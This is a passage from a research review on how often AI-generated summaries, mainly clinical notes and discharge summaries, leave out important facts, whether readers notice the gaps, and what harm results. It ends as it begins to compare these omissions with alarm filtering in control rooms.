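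A generic prompt gives a model little help in choosing which facts to include. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) deliberately told eight models only to read a text and summarise it in a given number of words. On 1,049 legal opinions, the model with the fewest gaps left out 27.8% of the facts in the key arguments and misstated 3.2%. The models covered courts' conclusions better than the issues and reasons behind them, so a reader may learn who won but not why. On 40 scientific articles, where the arguments are less spread out, the best model covered nearly as much as the human summaries did.

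Stating priorities in the prompt helps, though perhaps not by much. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Spot the BlindSpots*, had 20 models summarise 2,500 customer-service calls. An LLM judge gave the summaries an average of 4.64 out of 5 for general quality. But the summaries included only 54% of the types of specific detail in the calls, such as case numbers and callback numbers, and 67% of the types of action the agents took. A prompt aimed at the known gaps raised average coverage by at most 5.87%.

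A prompt that works with one model may not work with another. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026) found that careful prompt design improved notes considerably, but that the same prompt gave different results with different models. A hospital that changes its model should therefore test its prompts again.

Note templates also affect which facts a model includes. A template with headings for history, examination, assessment and plan has no obvious place for the daughter's help with dressing, so the model may put it in the history or leave it out. A heading for everyday activities would give it a place. Templates can also lose central facts, as when one scribe in Fox and colleagues' census dropped diagnoses from both of its note formats. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026) reports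 that clinicians restore missing or misplaced details and rewrite drafts to suit their specialty, and that a draft can capture a conversation accurately without being an appropriate note.

Language models may learn to omit facts from the human-written text they are trained on. Michael Weiner and colleagues found that clinicians' notes at the veterans' clinics they studied were less likely to cover psychosocial issues fully when the patient, rather than the clinician, had raised them. A model trained on such notes could learn to rarely include patients' own remarks about home life. Lin and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their omission detector, which learned from past summaries that may themselves lack important information. This explanation is plausible, but these studies don't trace any particular omission to training data.

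### Position in a long input

A fact's position in the source may also affect whether the model uses it. Earlier research found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle, an effect researchers call "lost in the middle". In hospital records, this bias would make models miss important facts, because a fact's importance has little to do with its position. Lin and colleagues found that a sentence's position was barely better than chance at predicting whether clinicians would include it (0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

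Basu reports the largest recent effect, from six older models' answers to 270 questions about patient records. Accuracy was highest, at 59.5%, when the answer lay 20% to 30% of the way through the record, and lowest, at 37.6%, when it lay 70% to 80% through. This 21.9-point gap compares the best of ten segments with the worst, so chance alone would produce some gap. Both segments also fall outside the middle, which Basu defines as 30% to 70% of the way through. Average accuracy was only 2 points lower in the middle (43.2%) than elsewhere (45.2%).

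Experiments on summaries also found that the order of the source articles had fairly small effects. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, in every possible order. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but position explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. It had no significant effect on shared wording or factual consistency.

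*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four small or older models on product reviews and news interviews. About 6% of the summaries were clearly more similar to the beginning of the source than to the middle.

In the legal opinions Elaraby and Litman studied, models covered key arguments less well when those arguments came later in the opinion. Across the full set, the correlations between position and coverage ranged from -0.14 to -0.21, so position accounted for less than 5% of the variation in coverage. These correlations could miss a dip in coverage in the middle, however, and the models did draw mostly on the beginnings and ends of the opinions.

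*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found the same pattern in every untrained model it tested, while human summaries drew evenly on the whole source in all but one collection. Further training on shuffled documents could reduce the bias but made the models' citations and evidence worse. The effect also depends on the task. In the word- and paragraph-level tasks in *MGAL* (2026), models were least accurate when the answer was in the middle of a document, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence.

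A fact's position in a long record or message thread probably causes some omissions from summaries, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 often left out relevant facts even when summarising a single short note.

### What better models can fix

Better speech recognition would recover some lost words, and models that accept longer inputs could read more of the record. Newer models may also be less likely to omit a fact because of where it appears in the text, and may keep more qualifiers.

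A model can leave out facts that matter even when the whole record fits within its input limit. In Lin and colleagues' study, the notes from a typical hospital stay should fit easily within the limit of the model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but two clinicians agreed on at least one meaningful omission in 24 of its 25 summaries.

The two clinicians often disagreed about individual sentences. At least one of them judged 141 of the flagged sentences to be meaningful omissions, but they agreed on only 71 of these. They were judging the same summaries for the same purpose, and their disagreement about what a summary should include wouldn't go away with a more capable model.

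A language model also cannot always tell who will read the summary. If the patient with sciatica says that she is applying for benefits, a capable model could infer that someone will need to know how far she can walk. If she doesn't apply until six months later, nothing in the conversation indicates that a benefits assessor will read the summary. A doctor writing the note by hand would have the same problem.

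Lin and colleagues suggest that a fact's importance should depend on who is asking, their specialty and their clinical question. Software could then write a new summary for the assessor when the claim arrives, if the source still exists. With an ambient scribe, the organisation may have deleted the recording and transcript by then, leaving only the summary written for the doctor.

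## Do readers notice what is missing?

A reader who notices that a summary lacks something can ask about it or look it up. Psychology experiments done decades before language models existed suggest that people often don't notice when information is missing.

### The fault-tree experiments

A fault tree is a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave experienced mechanics a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches were the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cases of a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

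The second group should have moved all the cases from the three missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only about half. In an invented example, mechanics with the full tree assign 40 cases to those three branches and 10 to "all other problems". Mechanics with the shorter tree should then assign 50 cases to "all other problems", but if they move only half of the 40, they assign 30. The other 20 go to the causes still listed, which then look more likely. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

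Fischhoff and colleagues judged the second group against the first group's estimates, not against records of why cars fail. People tend to give a cause more weight when a diagram splits it into named parts, so the full tree may have inflated some estimates. The experiment still shows that the mechanics' judgements depended on what the diagram listed, even though one branch carried an explicit notice, which few summaries have, that the list was incomplete.

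Consumer psychologists, including David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes, use the term omission neglect for the general tendency to judge from the information available without allowing for what is missing. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the fault-tree result. People may not think of causes that aren't on the page (availability), they may file a missing cause under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Russo and Kolzow found that availability was a broad problem and that ambiguity could add to it.

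*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a shortened tree, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

Expertise probably helps less with summaries than with fault trees. The branches missing from the fault trees were general categories, such as ignition failure, that any mechanic knows about. A surgeon similarly knows that a breast cancer summary should cover imaging, and may notice if it mentions no scans. But one of the Boston summaries left out that a biopsy clip had moved, and a surgeon couldn't know that about a particular patient from training.

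### The illusion of information adequacy

A more recent experiment more closely resembles reading only a summary. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 people in the United States about a fictional school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate, and both choices carried risks.

A control group read an article with seven points: three for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral. A second group read only the neutral point and the three for merging, and a third read only the neutral point and the three for staying separate. Nobody told these two groups that anything was missing.

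People who read about half the information rated it just as adequate as the control group rated the full set (a difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.02 either way). They also felt just as competent to decide. But their recommendations depended heavily on which version they read. In the control group, 55% favoured merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the case for it and 23% of those who read only the case against.

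People with half the information were also more confident than the control group, at 71 out of 100 against 65. But the shorter articles were also one-sided, so people may have felt surer because they had read nothing on the other side, not because they had fewer facts. A summary that dropped doubts and qualifiers, as many AI summaries do, would plausibly have the same effect, though one that left out facts at random might not.

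One objection is that the participants had no reason to suspect a gap, whereas anyone who reads a summary knows that it leaves things out. Gehlbach and colleagues accept that some readers will find the result too obvious to be interesting, but reply that people outside the laboratory often can't tell what they are missing either.

Another of their measures addresses the objection better. When they asked participants whether they still had questions about important details, the average answer was near the middle of the scale whichever version people had read. Participants had a general sense that they didn't know everything, but it was no stronger among those who had seen only half the arguments, so it didn't help them notice the omission.

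Some participants then read the points they had missed. Their confidence fell from 71 to 67, and as a whole they now favoured merging about as often as the control group, but about two thirds kept their original recommendation. The combined figure could also hide a lasting difference, because the two groups had started on opposite sides and their recommendations would partly cancel out.

### Readers who remember the event

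Doctors who check a scribe's draft of their own consultation have an advantage over the people in these experiments because they know what happened. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but these figures don't separate omissions from wrong words.

The evidence on omissions is indirect. In the California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians checking from memory reported an omission in 18% of their drafts. In the British audit by Draper and colleagues, people compared notes with checked transcripts and found a median of at least one omission per consultation for each of the seven products, so at least half of each product's summaries had an omission. The products and consultations were different, and the California physicians may have seen some gaps and decided they didn't matter.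 But a difference this large would also be expected if doctors overlooked many omissions in notes on their own patients.

### Physicians and AI-drafted replies

Biro and colleagues measured how many errors physicians catch by giving them AI drafts with a known number of errors. They reported the results in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), a different study from their test of two scribes. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages* describes the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each worked through 18 patient messages in a simulation. Every message came with an AI-drafted reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained a serious error.

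Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

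According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error. Medical Economics gives an exact count only for the ketoacidosis draft, which five physicians caught and 15 missed. About 13 physicians probably missed each of the other three drafts. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, or about 53 misses in 80 reviews, which leaves about 38 for those three. The epocrates range implies at least 39, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

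| Error in the draft | Kind of error | Physicians who caught it, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled medicine | Wrong statement | About 7 |
| Outdated vaccine advice | Wrong statement | About 7 |
| Possible blood clot not recognised | Missing warning | About 7 |
| Child's ketoacidosis not recognised | Missing warning | 5 |

Only one physician corrected all four errors. For each flawed draft, seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unchanged. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, several must have edited a draft and still left the error in. An edited note is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked it for gaps.

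Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made them less vigilant. If so, a more accurate tool could make its users less likely to catch the remaining errors.

### Are omissions harder to spot than wrong statements?

Many researchers, including O'Kane and colleagues, assume that readers are less likely to notice omissions than factual errors, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to correct. Fox and colleagues interpret the message study differently. They say the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each, so poor detection of omissions may be a particular weakness of AI checkers rather than of people. They call the comparison indicative only.

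The estimates in the table fit their reading. The physicians caught about 12 of 40 missing warnings (30%) and 14 of 40 wrong statements (35%). But with so few physicians, the margin of error on that five-point difference is about 20 points either way. The study also used only two drafts of each kind. If Biro and colleagues had planted a dose ten times too high instead of a misspelling, physicians might have caught far more of the wrong statements.

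The missing warnings also differ from omissions in a summary. The parent's message described the child's symptoms but presumably didn't name ketoacidosis, so the physician had to make a diagnosis to see what the draft lacked. The draft also attributed the symptoms to a stomach virus, which a physician could recognise as wrong. The only source to check was a short message next to the draft, whereas a physician checking a summary of a hospital stay may have hundreds of sentences to compare.

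Fox and colleagues also collected the other published figures they could find on how well people detect errors. Bedi and colleagues found that clinicians with the source alongside the summary caught 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues treat this as an optimistic upper limit. People in a review study know to look for errors, while a doctor reading between appointments is usually looking for an answer.

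The nearest comparison for wrong statements is a test in which two physicians judged whether medical texts contained an error. One was right 81% of the time and the other 69%. These figures aren't comparable with the 50.4%, because accuracy also counts the error-free texts that a physician correctly passed, and someone who never flagged anything would still score well above zero. They therefore don't show that omissions are harder to notice than errors.

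The number of omissions readers report depends on how many there are as well as on how many readers catch, so it doesn't show how good readers are at noticing them. The San Diego physicians who tried Epic's chart summariser reported missing information far more often than wrong information, but this may be because the summaries contained more omissions than errors of other kinds. If a set of summaries has 100 omissions and 20 invented statements, doctors who catch 30% of the omissions and 75% of the inventions will report 30 omissions and 15 inventions, although they are much worse at finding omissions.

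The common claim is plausible but poorly tested. A fair test would plant both kinds of error in the same summaries, match them for seriousness, and use many examples of each. The existing studies do support the simpler conclusion that people miss about half or more of omissions, even with the source in front of them.

### The NYU Langone trial

People who edit an AI summary may also treat it differently from one a colleague wrote. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested this at NYU Langone Health, using 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023 that each lasted four to eight days. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's own clinicians and one by Epic's summarising tool, which ran on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

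Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the accounts without being told who had written them. They had ten minutes with each patient's record and then three minutes to improve each account. They changed 31.5% of the AI drafts on average, compared with 44.8% of the physicians' drafts.

Eight attending physicians, who are fully qualified specialists, then compared the edited versions without knowing which had begun as an AI draft. They also had ten minutes with the record. Two of them rated each pair, making 200 comparisons. They judged that the physicians' version had fewer invented or erroneous statements in 52 comparisons, favoured the AI version in 19, and saw no difference in 129. In most of the 52, they rated the physicians' version only slightly better.

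According to Small and colleagues, this is the first evidence that AI drafts may lead clinicians who are short of time to make more documentation errors than they do now. Small told Becker's that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The residents may have trusted the AI drafts too much. A simpler explanation is that they were just as careful with the AI drafts, but those drafts contained more errors to begin with. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because the attendings rated only the edited versions, and nobody counted the errors in the drafts beforehand.

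There is some reason to expect more errors in those drafts. The models of the time couldn't take in a whole record, as newer models can, so the tool summarised each note, combined these into daily summaries, and wrote the account mostly from descriptions of what had changed each day. This often put events in the wrong order, and the attendings attributed many of the errors to sequence and awkward wording.

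The trial provides less evidence about omissions than about errors, but the evidence on omissions favours the AI drafts. The attendings' average rating for completeness was 3.0 on a scale from −10 (physicians' version much better) to 10 (AI version much better). Residents had added about 197 characters to each AI draft and 359 to each physicians' draft. The completeness ratings suggest that residents added less to the AI drafts because there were fewer gaps to fill, although the character counts alone could also mean that residents had overlooked gaps.

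However, the attendings judged whether an account thoroughly covered how the patient arrived, what treatment they had and how the stay ended. An account can do this and still lack an important test result. Ten minutes is also a short time to search the record of a six-day stay. If the model left out a fact that neither the residents nor the attendings came across, the account would have counted as complete in the trial.

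### How often readers open the source

In both studies, the researchers put the source in front of the physicians. At work, readers have to decide to open it themselves, and there is little evidence on how often they do.

The best available evidence comes from people using search engines. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, added an AI summary of the top five results to a search engine for social scientists and had 30 people search with and without it. Participants clicked on slightly fewer results with the summary, but the difference was too small to establish much. The page showed the summary in shortened form and participants rarely expanded it, so they could miss facts that it contained.

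Other research that Schott and colleagues cite is mixed. Two studies found that people who used AI tools to search visited significantly fewer original sources, and a third found the same pattern among 21 expert users. But in an eye-tracking study of Google's AI summaries, the summaries attracted attention without changing how often people clicked through.

Academic searchers are probably more willing than most readers to open sources, because they are searching for sources. Their search page also lists the results under the summary, a feature that clinical summaries usually lack. Schott and colleagues checked ten test summaries by the model they later used in the study, and twice recorded that a summary had left out a search result, although the model was prompted to mention all five. A user could still see the missing result in the list.

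None of these studies followed clinicians or caseworkers, so the evidence about them is only indirect. Officials in the asylum pilot spent less time on transcripts when they had a summary, and some of the Boston clinicians used the tool before reviewing the record themselves. Neither finding shows how much of the source they read. Even opening the source doesn't mean checking it for omissions, since someone may open a long record only to confirm one date.

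People may also open the source at the wrong times. In the school experiment, people given half the information felt it was as adequate as people given all of it did. This suggests that readers who open the source only when a summary feels incomplete will often not open it when it matters. A rule that ties opening the source to the type of decision would avoid this problem. For example, a surgeon could read the original imaging reports before every operation, however good the summary seems.

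### Readers with only the summary

A specialist with only a referral letter, or a caseworker who takes over a file after the recording is gone, can't open the source. The figures Fox and colleagues collected don't measure how often such readers notice that a summary lacks a relevant fact. The fault-tree and school experiments put people in a similar position, but neither used summaries of real cases.

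The closest figure in the collection is for 12 radiologists, who caught an average of 61.8% of the words missing from reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. They could detect these omissions from the surrounding text, as a reader could if a report described a lump "measuring cm". Some omissions in summaries leave similar clues. For example, a doctor who reads the advice for gastroenteritis without a diagnosis can see that something is missing before it.

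Other clues can mislead readers. For example, a fact may be missing from the section where they expect it but appear under another heading. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice this.

When an omission leaves no clue, careful reading can't reveal it. For example, two patients could have identically worded referral letters that don't mention a blood thinner, one because the patient doesn't take one and the other because the summary left out the patient's warfarin. Even an experienced, suspicious surgeon who has only the letters couldn't tell which patient takes warfarin.

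The surgeon can still ask every patient about blood thinners. This can reveal the missing fact even if no one notices that the summary omitted it, but it works only for facts that are important often enough to justify a standard question.

Researchers could test this directly by giving specialists referral letters with known facts removed and asking what else they wanted to know before seeing the patient. Some of the missing facts would leave a clue in the letter, and others would leave none. Questions about facts that left a clue would show how well specialists notice gaps, while questions about the others would show how much they ask about as a matter of routine.

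## Do omissions change decisions or cause harm?

Researchers have asked physicians how much harm a summary could do, tested whether summaries change people's choices, and looked for cases of actual harm. The physicians' ratings are mostly reassuring. The experiments show that one-sided summaries can change choices. There are too few recorded cases to show how often patients are harmed.

### Physicians' ratings of possible harm

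In May 2026, François Grolleau and colleagues at Stanford published a study in JAMA Network Open of MedAgentBrief, a tool that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft summaries of hospital stays. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the ten-week pilot, which began in August 2025 on a 24-bed unit. Every morning, the unit's 11 physicians received a draft for each of their patients by email and could use, edit or ignore it.

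The tool wrote 1,274 drafts covering 384 discharges. Physicians used an edited version of the AI text in the final summary for 219 of these discharges (57%). They gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two.

The physicians then rated how much harm each draft could do if nobody corrected it. They saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts, potential for mild harm in 11 and likely moderate harm in one. (The university's article reports 21 mild ratings, but that would make 110 ratings for 100 drafts.) Only 12 drafts had any rated potential for harm, so the physicians saw none in at least 13 of the 25 drafts with omissions.

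The paper sorts the missing content into three groups, which are quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Some drafts lacked plans for stable long-term conditions, some did not fully convey doubt about the diagnosis, and some mentioned a detail too briefly, which is a fault of emphasis more than an omission. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that many of the missing items were events that happened after the overnight draft, or laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes. The model could not have included these. In other cases, it had the detail but did not prioritize it.

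The moderate rating concerned a patient who had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. The draft did not mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment, or that the oral antibiotics were preventive and for an unrelated condition. A GP reading the draft could have concluded that the infection still needed treatment. Two independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk, so doctors disagreed about how risky the omission was even when they knew what was missing.

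The ratings may understate the risk. Physicians had used 88 of the 100 rated drafts, and only 12 came from the 165 discharges where they had not used the draft. A physician who rejected a draft because of a serious gap may not have filled in the form. The raters also knew the patients, while the doctor who takes over after discharge may know only what is in the summary. The paper reports that physicians could identify the omissions during review, but the count comes from their feedback, so it could not include omissions they overlooked.

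A hundred ratings are also too few to rule out rare, severe harm. If 3% of drafts could cause severe harm, a random sample of 100 would contain no such drafts about 5% of the time. In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, 3% would be 600 drafts.

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares model-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Physicians rated each summary's potential for harm from 0 to 7 without knowing who had written it. Both averages were low, at 0.84 for the model's summaries and 0.36 for the physician-written summaries. The ratings cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how much of the difference came from omissions.

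### Experiments on what people choose

A harm rating is a prediction about what a reader would do. Researchers can observe the reader's choice directly in an experiment, but most experiments so far have studied shoppers and members of the public.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how AI summaries of product reviews affect buyers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, though the university describes it as "32% more likely". Alessa and colleagues also found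 that people would pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading the summary.

The researchers chose summaries that had turned a negative or neutral review into a positive one. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered four small or older models, Alessa and colleagues found this kind of change in only about 4% of product-review summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. The 84% therefore shows the effect of unusually favourable summaries, and an average AI summary might have no such effect.

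The baseline is also uncertain. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* describes participants choosing between two makers of the same kind of product. If that is right, 52% is close to chance, and the figures show which product people preferred rather than how many would have bought one at all.

The experiment does little to isolate the effect of omission. A summary can be more positive than the original review because it leaves out a complaint, softens it, or exaggerates the praise. Summaries are also shorter than the reviews, and no group read accurate summaries of the same length, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the change in tone.

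Positive summaries may be more common on real websites than among those four models. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.94 for the summaries and 0.71 for the reviews, and the gap was larger for hotels with low ratings. A summary that reports only what most guests liked would produce such a gap even if every sentence were accurate. The study did not measure whether the summaries changed which hotels people booked.

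A field experiment on car buyers comes closer to testing omission, because it varied whether the summary included the car's weaknesses. In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with a car-sales website in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. They randomly assigned 152,634 shoppers to see either no review summary or one of six kinds. Three kinds listed strengths and weaknesses, and the other three listed only strengths. The label also varied. The table gives the number of purchases in each of these six groups of roughly 22,000 shoppers.

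| Label on the summary | Strengths and weaknesses | Strengths only |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 70 | 85 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 97 | 110 |
| "AI-Generated" | 38 | 87 |

In all three rows, shoppers bought more cars when the summary left out the weaknesses. The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The gap was large only under the AI label, where shoppers bought more than twice as many cars.

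Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers thought the weaknesses listed by the AI were widespread because they believed it had processed a large number of reviews. If so, leaving out a fact changes a decision most when the reader would have trusted it. AI-labelled summaries with weaknesses also led to more appointments with dealers than those without (2,164 against 1,768), so shoppers who knew about the weaknesses asked more questions but bought less often. The experiment shows that an omission can change an expensive decision, but not that it makes the decision worse, because it did not test whether the extra buyers were later unhappy with their cars.

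People in these experiments may not have been able to easily see the missing facts elsewhere. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries whose missing facts appeared elsewhere on the same page. The preregistered experiment showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some pages also had a 100-word AI summary that the researchers had told the model to limit to either the benefits or the harms.

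On a six-point scale, people who saw a summary of the benefits had attitudes about 0.38 points more favourable than people who saw no summary. A summary of the harms made attitudes about 0.40 points less favourable. These shifts were modest, but they occurred even though participants could read the other side on the same page. Only the summaries of harms had a clear effect on their own on what people intended to do and which policies they supported.

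Xu and colleagues did not include a balanced summary, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of leaving out one side from the effect of repeating the other. Participants also could not click on the results, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes. A caseworker deciding a case might read the rest of the page more carefully than they did.

The effect was much larger in the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, where people could not see the missing arguments at all. The comparison is loose because people may already have opinions about fluoride, but not about a fictional school. Still, the difference is what we would expect if showing people the source reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it.

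### Recorded harm

None of these experiments observed an injury. Evidence of injuries would have to come from incident reports, complaints and lawsuits, and there is little of it. Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes. Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer it interviewed, warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero", since such cases can take a long time to move through the courts.

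Some reports describe errors or risks without linking them to an injury. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California who reported that their scribe often produced inaccurate notes that needed correcting, and that it risked missing clinical nuances. Healthwatch England's case, in which a summary lacked an instruction to renew a migraine drug, is more specific but doesn't document an injury either.

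Safety agencies have only recently begun to look for AI in their incident data. The Patient Safety Authority in Pennsylvania published Matthew Taylor's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), a preliminary study of its own database. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, has added AI to a reporting network it has run since 1972, according to HIT Consultant. A database can't show much about omissions until the people who file reports know that AI was involved and say so.

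The Patient Safety Authority gives two reasons why safety event reports may not capture harm involving AI. Staff may not understand how AI contributed to an event, so they leave its role out of the report. And when a clinician follows a poor recommendation from an AI tool, people may discover the mistake only much later. Both problems are likely to be worse for omissions, because there is no wrong statement for anyone to find.

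Suppose a scan shows a shadow on a patient's kidney, and the radiologist advises another scan in six months. The AI summary of the hospital stay leaves this out. The GP doesn't order the scan, and two years later the patient turns out to have kidney cancer. To trace the harm to the summary, an investigator would have to establish that:

- the hospital record contained the advice, and the model received it
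- the draft left it out, and no later editor deleted it
- the GP relied on the summary and did not hear about the shadow in another way
- the GP would otherwise have ordered the scan
- an earlier scan would have led to a better outcome

An investigator could settle the first point, and perhaps the second, from the hospital's records if the hospital has kept the drafts. The third depends on what the GP remembers, and the last two concern events that never happened. An investigator who reads only the GP's file will see only that the doctor failed to order a scan. With an ambient scribe, even the first point may be impossible to establish, because the organisation may have deleted the recording.

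Omissions can also spread. A National Academies presentation describes how a doctor signs a note that lacks a symptom, other systems copy the note, and the next AI summary presents it as confirmed history. A summary that later contributes to harm may therefore match its source note, because the information was already missing there.

The lack of court cases is therefore weak evidence of safety, because cases would also be lacking if omissions sometimes caused harm and nobody made the connection. In scribe audits, most omissions were rated mild, which gives some support to the view that they rarely cause harm, but those ratings are predictions too.

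### Harm from records that nobody reads

A summary can also prevent harm, because decision-makers often don't have time to read the full record. April Liang, a physician who took part in the Stanford pilot, told the university that one draft summary highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but which the patient's regular doctors needed to know about. Liang said the draft had pointed out things she "wasn't fully aware of". She found the tool most useful for complicated patients she met shortly before they went home, when she would have had the least chance to read their full records.

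Summaries written by people also have flaws. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* cites more than fifteen years of research that found conventional discharge reports were often late, incomplete or without a usable plan, with measurable effects on patient safety. This is stronger evidence of actual harm than exists for AI summaries, but mainly because researchers have had longer to collect it.

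Whether a summary helps depends on what its reader would otherwise have read. Suppose a record contains ten facts that matter to a decision. A doctor with five minutes would find six by skimming the record, while an AI summary contains eight. On average, the doctor is better informed with the summary. But the two omitted facts may be among the six the doctor would have found, and a patient whose treatment depends on one of those two is then worse off. A doctor who would otherwise have read the whole record misses two facts by reading only the summary.

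Some evidence suggests that clinicians can save time with AI summaries without making worse judgements. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a small pilot with records of heart-failure patients, physicians who relied on AI summaries often reviewed charts faster and were no less accurate. But the tool worked from a list of items relevant to heart failure, so the result may not hold for a patient with an unexpected problem. The Home Office also found that decisions were of similar quality with and without its asylum summaries, but specialists had already removed the faulty ones.

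In the Stanford pilot, two-thirds of physicians thought the tool saved them time, but the records showed a saving of at most about three minutes per summary, which was not statistically significant. The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but only ten physicians answered both surveys and there was no comparison group. A real reduction in burnout could help patients if less exhausted doctors make fewer mistakes.

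A direct test would randomly assign discharges to AI-drafted or physician-written summaries and then count missed follow-up tests, medication errors and readmissions. If 5% of patients missed a follow-up test with physicians' summaries and 6% did with AI drafts, the trial would need about 8,100 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Stanford pilot covered 384 discharges in total.

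## How does an omission in a summary differ from a filtered alarm?

Control rooms in power stations and chemical plants can receive more alarms than their operators can read, so software hides some of them. The software may hide an alarm that the operator needed, just as a summary may leave out a fact that its reader needed. But engineers can usually list the hidden alarms and count how many were hidden by mistake, and doing the same for facts left out of a summary is much harder.

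### How alarm filtering works

An engineer defines each alarm in advance by choosing a measurement, such as the pressure in a pipe, and a limit called the setpoint. The alarm sounds when the measurement passes the limit. Hospital monitors work similarly. Staff might set one to sound if a patient's blood oxygen stays below 90% for ten seconds, so that it doesn't sound every time the sensor slips.

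An alarm setpoint close to normal values gives an early warning but also produces alarms about harmless fluctuations. According to NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's control-room guidelines, operators become less likely to respond if many alarms are false, especially when their other work is demanding.

Software then applies rules to decide which alarms to show. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial software, gives the example of a unit that staff have taken offline. Low-level alarms from its equipment are meaningless, so the software suppresses them. IEC 62682, the international standard for alarms in the process industries, describes such alarms as "suppressed by design". EEMUA, an engineering association that publishes the widely used alarm guide EEMUA 191, similarly defines a suppressed alarm as one that logical rules hold back even though the condition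 behind it is present.

Other rules deal with chains of events. If a compressor stops, dozens of pressures and flows may pass their limits within seconds. "First-out" alarming identifies the first alarm, which often points to the cause. *Applying Alarm Management* (Alford et al., 2019) lists it among the techniques in the technical reports for ISA-18.2, the US counterpart of IEC 62682. *Practical alarm filtering* describes a filtering method that reduced alarm messages at a chemical processing facility by 90%.

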